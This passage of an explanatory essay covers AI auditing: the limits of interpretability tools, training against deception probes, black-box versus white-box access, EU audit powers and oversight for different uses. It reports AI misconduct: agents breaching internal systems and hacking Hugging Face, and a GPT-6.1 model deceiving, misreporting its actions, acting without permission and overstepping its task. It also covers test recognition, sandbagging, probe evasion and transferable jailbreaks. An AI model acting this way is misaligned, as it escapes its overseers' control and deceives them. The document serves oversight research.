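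These experiments gave the researchers reliable answers for testing tools that look inside a model. The researchers showed a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models it examined. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 also tried overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools, but failed.

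The tools' output changed Opus's predictions, but it misled Opus about as often as it helped. The output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause only 0.6% of the time. An auditor looking for a planted flaw may not need that connection. If a model is hiding a secret word, a tool may reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which is suspicious in itself. A natural behaviour usually has an ordinary cause that is already in the prompt, so the insurer could not tell from a readout showing "northern postcode" and "payment" which of its two assistants it had.

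This is evidence against three tools, not against looking inside models in general. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradient attribution, which had worked best in Pando. They also excluded steering and other interventions, because these would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. And they could use only behaviours whose causes can be revealed by editing the prompt, which an auditor could do without internal tools. Such tools are supposed to be most useful where that isn't possible, for example when a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for the harder ones. An experiment by Donnelly and colleagues supports this view, since internal readouts could not reliably predict a model's private signal that it was being tested.

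One defence of internal tools is that they give auditors ideas to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. In all four cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that researchers should compare a tool's ideas with those of a capable model that can't see inside the model being audited.

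Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the improvement is no evidence that a model can use special knowledge of its own computation.

### Could internal tools rule out deception?

Amodei argues for interpretability largely because deception seems much harder to disguise in a model's internal computation than in its outputs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but now thinks internal methods also fall short of the standard it applies to external ones.

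Nanda's main objection is that auditors can't prove a model isn't deceptive, because they may have overlooked the signs. Current tools capture only part of what happens in a model, and researchers rarely have a correct answer to check the tools' output against. Models also seem to contain many small, messy rules alongside the tidier mechanisms that researchers have described. Nanda guesses that deception would be among the tidier mechanisms, but isn't sure. A capable enough model might also learn to organise its computation in ways that the tools can't read.

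AuditBench gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose an audit finds the flaw in 58% of flawed models, the best rate in that benchmark, and never raises a false alarm. If one model in ten has such a flaw, the chance that a model has it after a clean audit is:

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

That is less than half the original 10%, so the audit is worth doing, but it comes nowhere near ruling the flaw out.

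Nanda is talking about very high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, in systems far more capable than people. The argument is partly a forecast about research, and Nanda accepts that AI systems doing research could prove it wrong. Nanda doesn't expect external methods to reach that standard either.

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. How much it adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. If a monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions, a probe misses 40%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 8%. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, adding it catches no additional dangerous actions. An internal tool can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than an external one. Nanda also expects a positive finding to be more informative than a negative one, because auditors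 can test a suspected mechanism by other means.

### Does training on an internal readout ruin it as a check?

Goodfire wants developers to use interpretability during training as well as afterwards, an approach it calls "intentional design". Developers would examine what each training example is about to teach the model and let it learn only what they want. If the examples were arithmetic solutions written in pirate slang, the model could learn the arithmetic without the slang.

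The objection is that training on these tools' signals could destroy their value as an independent check. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or it can leave the model deceptive but change how its activations represent deception, so that the probe no longer detects it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". Goodfire acknowledges that naive versions fail in this way.

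Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, took two models that complied with harmful requests and a third that sometimes lied, and used probes to train them. When the harmfulness probes stayed fixed, the training penalty fell to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the models changed, behaviour improved, and the third model's score for honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

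New probes trained on the finished models worked almost as well as probes on the original models. For harmfulness, their AUC (where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the originals. Nanda had guessed that regularly retraining the probe would make the method more effective, and it did. But Nanda had also guessed that retraining would be more likely to leave the model hard to probe, which didn't happen here.

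As a side effect of the training, the models often responded to harmful requests with garbled text or reinterpreted them, and rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The models responded in these ways because a probe can penalise a bad answer without indicating what a good one would be.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the original probe still worked after the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but not after it learned by imitating examples. Newly trained probes could detect toxicity in both cases. However, toxicity is easy to see in a model's outputs, so a probe is less useful for detecting it than it would be for detecting deception.

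In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) later studied what happens to the lost information, using a problem much like the insurer's. In their training photographs, every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water, so a model could learn to recognise either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. They then located the background in the model's activations by comparing the same 64 birds on both backgrounds, and penalised the model for relying on it. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

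The original background detector stopped working under some versions of the penalty. Fel and colleagues found three possible reasons. The model may represent the background in a different direction, no longer represent it, or represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read. In one test of a method for erasing the background, even a newly trained linear probe scored close to chance (an AUC of 0.59), while a more flexible probe still scored above 0.98. An auditor who tried only linear probes would have concluded that the information was almost gone. In most of their experiments, though, a new linear probe recovered it.

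These results are encouraging for Goodfire's approach, but a new probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Researchers can easily label harmful text or the background of a photograph. If a model has a hidden objective that nobody suspects, they may have no examples to label.

McGrath offers two ways to protect the tools. One is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which reads the new version's text. Changes to the new version's activations then can't affect the score unless they change the text. Goodfire used this method in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce hallucinations, and McGrath reports that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. A relatively small part of the reduction came from the model making fewer things up, and more came from corrections placed in its answers.

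McGrath also proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Developers could, for example, use sparse autoencoders during training and reserve activation oracles for the final audit. McGrath concedes that the two sets may share assumptions about how models represent information, so training that makes one set fail could weaken the other. The reserved tools would also have to be reliable, and activation oracles have so far helped with some of AuditBench's planted behaviours but not with the natural ones that Karvonen and colleagues studied.

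Nanda thinks researchers should study training on internal readouts before deciding whether to forbid it. All training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat activations differently from outputs. Nanda also doesn't yet trust any lie detector, so it is unclear how much developers would lose if training spoiled the readouts.

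## When are external methods enough, and when are they not?

Tools for inspecting a model's internals don't yet reliably find hidden flaws, so most organisations will keep relying on prompts, documents and output tests. Whether these are enough depends on what the organisation uses the model for. Researchers and a professional auditor argued about this in 2024, partly because they had different uses in mind.

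### What an audit is for

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted the access that an auditor might have into levels:

| Level | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and read the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Run any internal analysis through the developer's software, but not copy the weights |
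| White-box | Read the weights and activations, and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | See how the developer built and uses the system, including code, training data and internal test results |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other four. An auditor could have a developer's training records but only a chat window to the model. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models had black-box access and a few summary documents.

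The paper listed five weaknesses of black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five in her mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

| Objection from Casper and colleagues | Reply from O'Neil |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones to test | Auditors can use records of how the system treated real people |
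| Auditors can't study the system's parts separately | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes |
| Black-box explanations are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so test for harm |
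| The results give little help with repairs | Repair is an engineer's job, and an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest |

The two sides hardly disagree about studying a system's parts or repairing it. O'Neil accepts that black-box audits do neither and thinks they shouldn't. If the insurer's records show that the assistant refuses southern customers who sent full documentation, the auditor has found the harm and can leave the cause to engineers, who may well need internal access to find it.

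They do disagree about whether records and statistical tests are enough to detect harm. Records have a big advantage over most test sets because the inputs are real. Suppose again that one in ten of the insurer's claims after launch comes from a southern customer with proof of loss. After 1,000 claims, the records would include about 100 such customers, all refused, alongside northern customers with similar papers who were paid. An auditor who compared the two groups would be very unlikely to miss the pattern.

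By then, the assistant would have refused 100 valid claims, and the 200 old claims would not have revealed the pattern before launch. The documents rule and the postcode rule do equally well until the southern claims change and the postcode rule fails, so the assistant's reasoning matters even to someone who cares only about harm. A reply under the post, apparently O'Neil's, says that even a system you think you understand needs constant monitoring. That is sensible advice for an organisation that can tolerate learning about a failure after it has happened.

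The two sides were also thinking of different systems. O'Neil audits algorithms that already make decisions about people, and mentions how an algorithm from the health company Optum treated Black patients. Casper and colleagues were mainly concerned with general-purpose models, some of them unreleased, and with failures an attacker might cause. An unreleased model has no records of use, and records of ordinary customers reveal little about attackers.

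*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit and leaves open which situations call for more. It also argues that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a model that can recognise a test, since it may behave differently when tested.

### What more access adds

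Some parts of the case for internal access have held up better than others since 2024, and the strongest part concerns attacks. An auditor who can calculate gradients can use them to find which small changes to an input would most increase the chance of a failure, instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, this produces jailbreaks that look like gibberish and that a person would be very unlikely to try. Some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one, so an auditor without access to a model's internals can sometimes use another model's instead.

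Retraining can also bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. The later sandbagging game supported this, although retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too.

The argument for interpretability is weaker. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Output tests can only collect examples in which it didn't. The auditor could instead try to train a classifier to tell, from the activations alone, whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If this proved impossible, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't pander. But a capable model has to register what a user wrote to answer it, so the classifier will nearly always succeed, and its success wouldn't show that the model panders. If the classifier failed, it might just have been too simple to detect the difference. In later experiments,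 including AuditBench and Pando, interpretability tools have had mixed results at best.

Outside-the-box access gets less attention but may often be the most useful kind for the effort involved. A note on where the insurer's 200 test claims came from would have shown that one office collected proof and the other sent only claims without it. An auditor who read it could have spotted the flaw in the test without running the model. Casper and colleagues give a similar example, in which knowing that a developer hired an unrepresentative group of people to produce training data suggests which biases to look for.

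Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. The paper suggests three safeguards: software that runs an auditor's analysis without handing over the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and contracts like those in financial auditing. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Even when the developer withholds the weights, an auditor can sometimes calculate them from other numbers. For example, if an activation of 2 contributes 6 to the next layer, the weight connecting them must be 3.

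### Five questions about a particular use

For an operator, these arguments come down to five questions:

1. **Can someone fully check each output before using it?** If so, the operator can reject a bad output however the model produced it.
2. **Is the harm from one failure small and reversible?** If so, the operator can let some failures happen, find them and put them right.
3. **Do the test cases match real use?** A measured failure rate applies only to inputs like the ones in the test.
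4. **Could the model tell that it is being tested?** If so, good results may describe only its behaviour under test.
5. **Does the purpose require the reason for a decision as well as an error rate?** A customer whose claim the insurer refuses will want to know why, and a failure rate of 1% doesn't answer that.

When nobody can check every output, whether external methods are enough depends largely on how much harm a failure does. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, there could still be up to 50 mistakes in 50,000 claims, by the rule of three. If each mistake costs 400 to correct, the total is at most 20,000, which an insurer could accept. If a failure means that an agent deletes a client's records, even one is too many.

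If the harm is reversible, the operator can also rely on reviewing decisions afterwards. Suppose it reviews a random share q of them and recognises every failure that it sees. Then:

average number of failures up to and including the first one found = 1/q

With a 5% review, that is 20 failures, with a total cost of 8,000 at the same cost per mistake. The result doesn't depend on how often the model fails or on whether anyone chose good test cases. It also doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test, because the operator selects decisions to review after the model has made them. This is the strongest argument for O'Neil's position, but it doesn't help where the first failure is a disaster.

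Here is how the questions come out for four uses:

| | Machine-checked proof | Insurance assistant | Drafting tool | Agent with credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone fully check each output? | Yes, if the formal statement is right | Not at a reasonable cost | Only with enough time and the source documents | No |
| Is the harm small and reversible? | Usually | Mostly | Usually | Often not |
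| Do the tests match real use? | Doesn't matter | Not the original 200 claims | Partly | Rarely |
| Could the model recognise a test? | Doesn't matter | Unlikely in the live queue | Possibly | Yes |
| Does anyone need the reason? | Not the model's | Yes, for refusals | Rarely | Yes, after an incident |

### A machine-checked proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules of logic from the axioms or from results it has already checked. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true given the axioms. The proof covers every case of the theorem, even when there are infinitely many and testing could not cover them all.

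The model's internal process is irrelevant here because the proof has to pass the same check whether the model found it through a deep idea or by blind search, and whether or not it treated the task as a test.

The guarantee depends on the kernel and the axioms. Kernels are small so that people can inspect them, and a second, independently written checker can check the proof again. A dishonest or unfinished proof might add an axiom that assumes the result, or fill a gap with a placeholder. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, which exposes both.

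The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Take the twin prime conjecture, which says that pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13, never run out. A correct formal version would say:

for every number n, there is a number p greater than n such that p and p + 2 are both prime

If someone leaves out "greater than n", the statement requires only one such pair, and p = 3 always works, since 3 and 5 are both prime. The kernel would rightly accept this as a valid proof of a trivial statement. Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction on non-negative whole numbers makes 2 − 3 equal 0, so a formula that looks familiar may not mean what it means on paper.

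Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. This check matters most when the model also wrote the statement, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards statements that are easy to prove. It is safer for a person to finalize the statement before the model starts the proof.

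The check covers only the proof. If the model worked as an agent on a computer with internet access, the kernel does not check what else the model did there. And few outputs have an equivalent of the kernel. A program that passes all its tests, for example, can still fail on an input that nobody tried.

### The insurance assistant

Checking each recommendation fully would mean handling the claim twice, which would leave the insurer little reason to use the assistant. The harm from a wrongful refusal is mostly reversible, because the company can reopen the claim and pay late. But some customers never appeal, and a family that can't afford a plumber in the meantime may have a ruined floor. The insurer should therefore review a random sample of refusals instead of waiting for complaints.

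An organisation can fix its test of a claims assistant without looking inside the model. For the first few weeks, staff could decide every claim while the assistant makes recommendations that nobody acts on, so the test cases would be real claims.

The reason for a decision is harder to get. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions in the EU may have a right to an explanation. They also cite a report from NIST, the US standards institute, under which an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably meet this standard.

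The insurer can learn part of the reason for a refusal by changing one fact in the file and running both versions several times. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box explanations like this are often misleading, and implausible edits did distort the swap tests on retrieved documents. A careful edit is still informative, and if the insurer used an open model, gradient attribution could suggest which facts to change.

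The insurer could remove much of the difficulty by having the assistant answer factual questions about each file, such as whether it contains a dated invoice, and having an ordinary program apply the policy's rules to the answers. The insurer could then tell the customer which rule it had applied. A postcode might still affect how the model reads an invoice, but only by causing a wrong answer, which staff could check against the file.

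External methods are probably enough for this use if they include random review, realistic test cases and edited files, but the 200 old claims were not enough on their own.

### A drafting tool whose user reviews every text

When a tool drafts letters and a person reads each one before sending it, that review is a full check only if the reader could have found the mistake. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) makes this point about military systems that recommend targets, citing reports of officers who approved recommendations in as little as 20 seconds, which they spent mainly confirming a demographic characteristic. It argues that oversight fails when people have to work too fast, lack the underlying data or belong to an organisation that rewards speed.

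Similar arithmetic applies in an office, where the stakes are lower. Someone who reviews 60 letters a day at 20 seconds each needs 20 minutes. If each letter contains ten facts and each fact takes 30 seconds to look up, checking them all takes five hours. An organisation that bought the tool to save time will be tempted to choose the 20-minute review, which catches bad grammar and a rude tone but not a wrong date.

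Some faults don't appear in any single letter. The tool might write slightly colder replies to people with foreign names, and each reply would look acceptable on its own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists signals that emerge only in aggregate as one of the difficulties of human oversight. To find this fault, the organisation has to compare many letters, or have the tool draft the same letter to recipients with different names.

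The organisation can also test its reviewers by adding known errors to some drafts and counting how many they catch. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 90% of those, one letter in 200 still goes out with a serious error. But catching 18 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate of about 68% to 99%, so a small trial gives only a rough estimate. This kind of review is still good enough for routine letters, but someone reviewing a court filing needs the sources open and time to read them.

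### An agent with access credentials

An agent with credentials (passwords or keys that let it act in other systems) can do damage, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, before anyone reviews its output. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes.

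Tests are weakest for agents, because an agent encounters websites, documents and error messages that no tester foresaw, and it can look for signs that it is being tested. Internal tools aren't yet reliable enough to make up for this.

The operator can do more by limiting the damage a failure can do. If a purchasing agent's payment card has a daily limit of 1,000 and someone reviews its purchases every evening, the company can lose at most 1,000 on the card before a person notices, whatever the model's weights contain. Backups, read-only access and human approval for deletions work in the same way. These limits don't require anyone to predict the model's behaviour, but they can fail, as one did because of a configuration mistake in the security exercises that Anthropic investigated.

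For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a combination of such safeguards: stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block the company's own use of a model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. A model can evidently do harm during training, so a test just before release may come too late.

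### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, alignment tests stopped the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy than before but fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users what it had done, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

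The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

This is a better outcome than the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released despite its testers' doubts. The news reports don't say whether the tests used internal methods, but the faults they describe are all visible in a model's actions and messages. A bad result is also easier to interpret than a clean one, which may only mean that the model noticed it was being tested.

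Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. That is a reasonable plan, but repeated attempts make a passing test result less convincing. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes a flawed model 10% of the time. If a developer submits five flawed versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The final version therefore needs tests that played no part in its development, as does a prompt that an operator keeps rewriting.

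Jackson mainly objects that OpenAI made the decision alone. A company loses money by holding back a model, and its competitors may not hold back theirs. On the day of the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Someone has to decide how bad a test result must be to stop a release, and making tests more accurate doesn't determine who that should be.

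### What regulators can demand

The EU has given a public authority some of this power. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested isn't enough to tell whether the developer is complying with the law. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

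The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access can mean in practice. It covers every level in Casper and colleagues' scheme, at least in part:

- an interface for sending the model inputs;
- the weights and the source code;
- the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs;
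- anything else that the developer's own employees can use.

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely demand all of this. It may also require the developer to switch off software that records what the evaluators do. This addresses Casper and colleagues' concern that a developer who knows the test inputs can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the flaw. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement and sees a risk of serious damage.

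The rules go well beyond what Google wanted in 2021. While lobbying on the draft Act, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated and feared that black-box audits would become the permanent norm. That hasn't happened in the EU, at least on paper.

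Legal access doesn't make the tools better. An expert with a model's weights still has to work out what they imply, and may learn more from retraining the model or reading the developer's test reports than from a sparse autoencoder. The Act also gives these powers to the Commission, not to the developer's customers. An insurer that builds its assistant on someone else's model still sees only inputs and outputs, although the Act allows it to lodge a complaint.

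### How long present methods may last

The answers to the five questions can change when a developer releases a new model. In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, an assessment of how far people will still be able to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems as the technology develops. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups, and reviewed the research. They concluded that the conditions present methods depend on are likely to weaken unless developers intervene.

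*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary from the AI Security Institute, says that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems because models reason in readable text, have a limited ability to game evaluations, and represent information internally in ways that people can partly interpret. The report describes more than 20 ways in which these conditions could fail. Some of the pressure on them is already visible, such as models' growing ability to recognise tests.

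Internal methods are on the list too. An organisation can't assume it can fall back on them when output tests stop working, because a future model's activations may be harder to read than today's. The institute considers the newer techniques too immature to make up for the expected losses.

The experts disagreed about several points that affect the choice of method. One was whether developers will adopt "latent reasoning", in which a model reasons in its internal state without writing the reasoning down. Adopting it would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. They also disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, and whether watching and blocking an agent's actions will be enough to prevent harm. If it will, an operator can worry less about the agent's reasons for acting. These are forecasts by people with varied interests, and we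 can't tell from interviews who is right.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. This would take fewer resources than most safety research, and without it some of the loss could go unnoticed. An operator could likewise ask the five questions again whenever it changes models. For the insurance assistant and the agent, the answers may well get worse. The check on a mathematical proof should remain reliable for much longer, because the kernel applies the same rules of logic however capable or evasive the model becomes.
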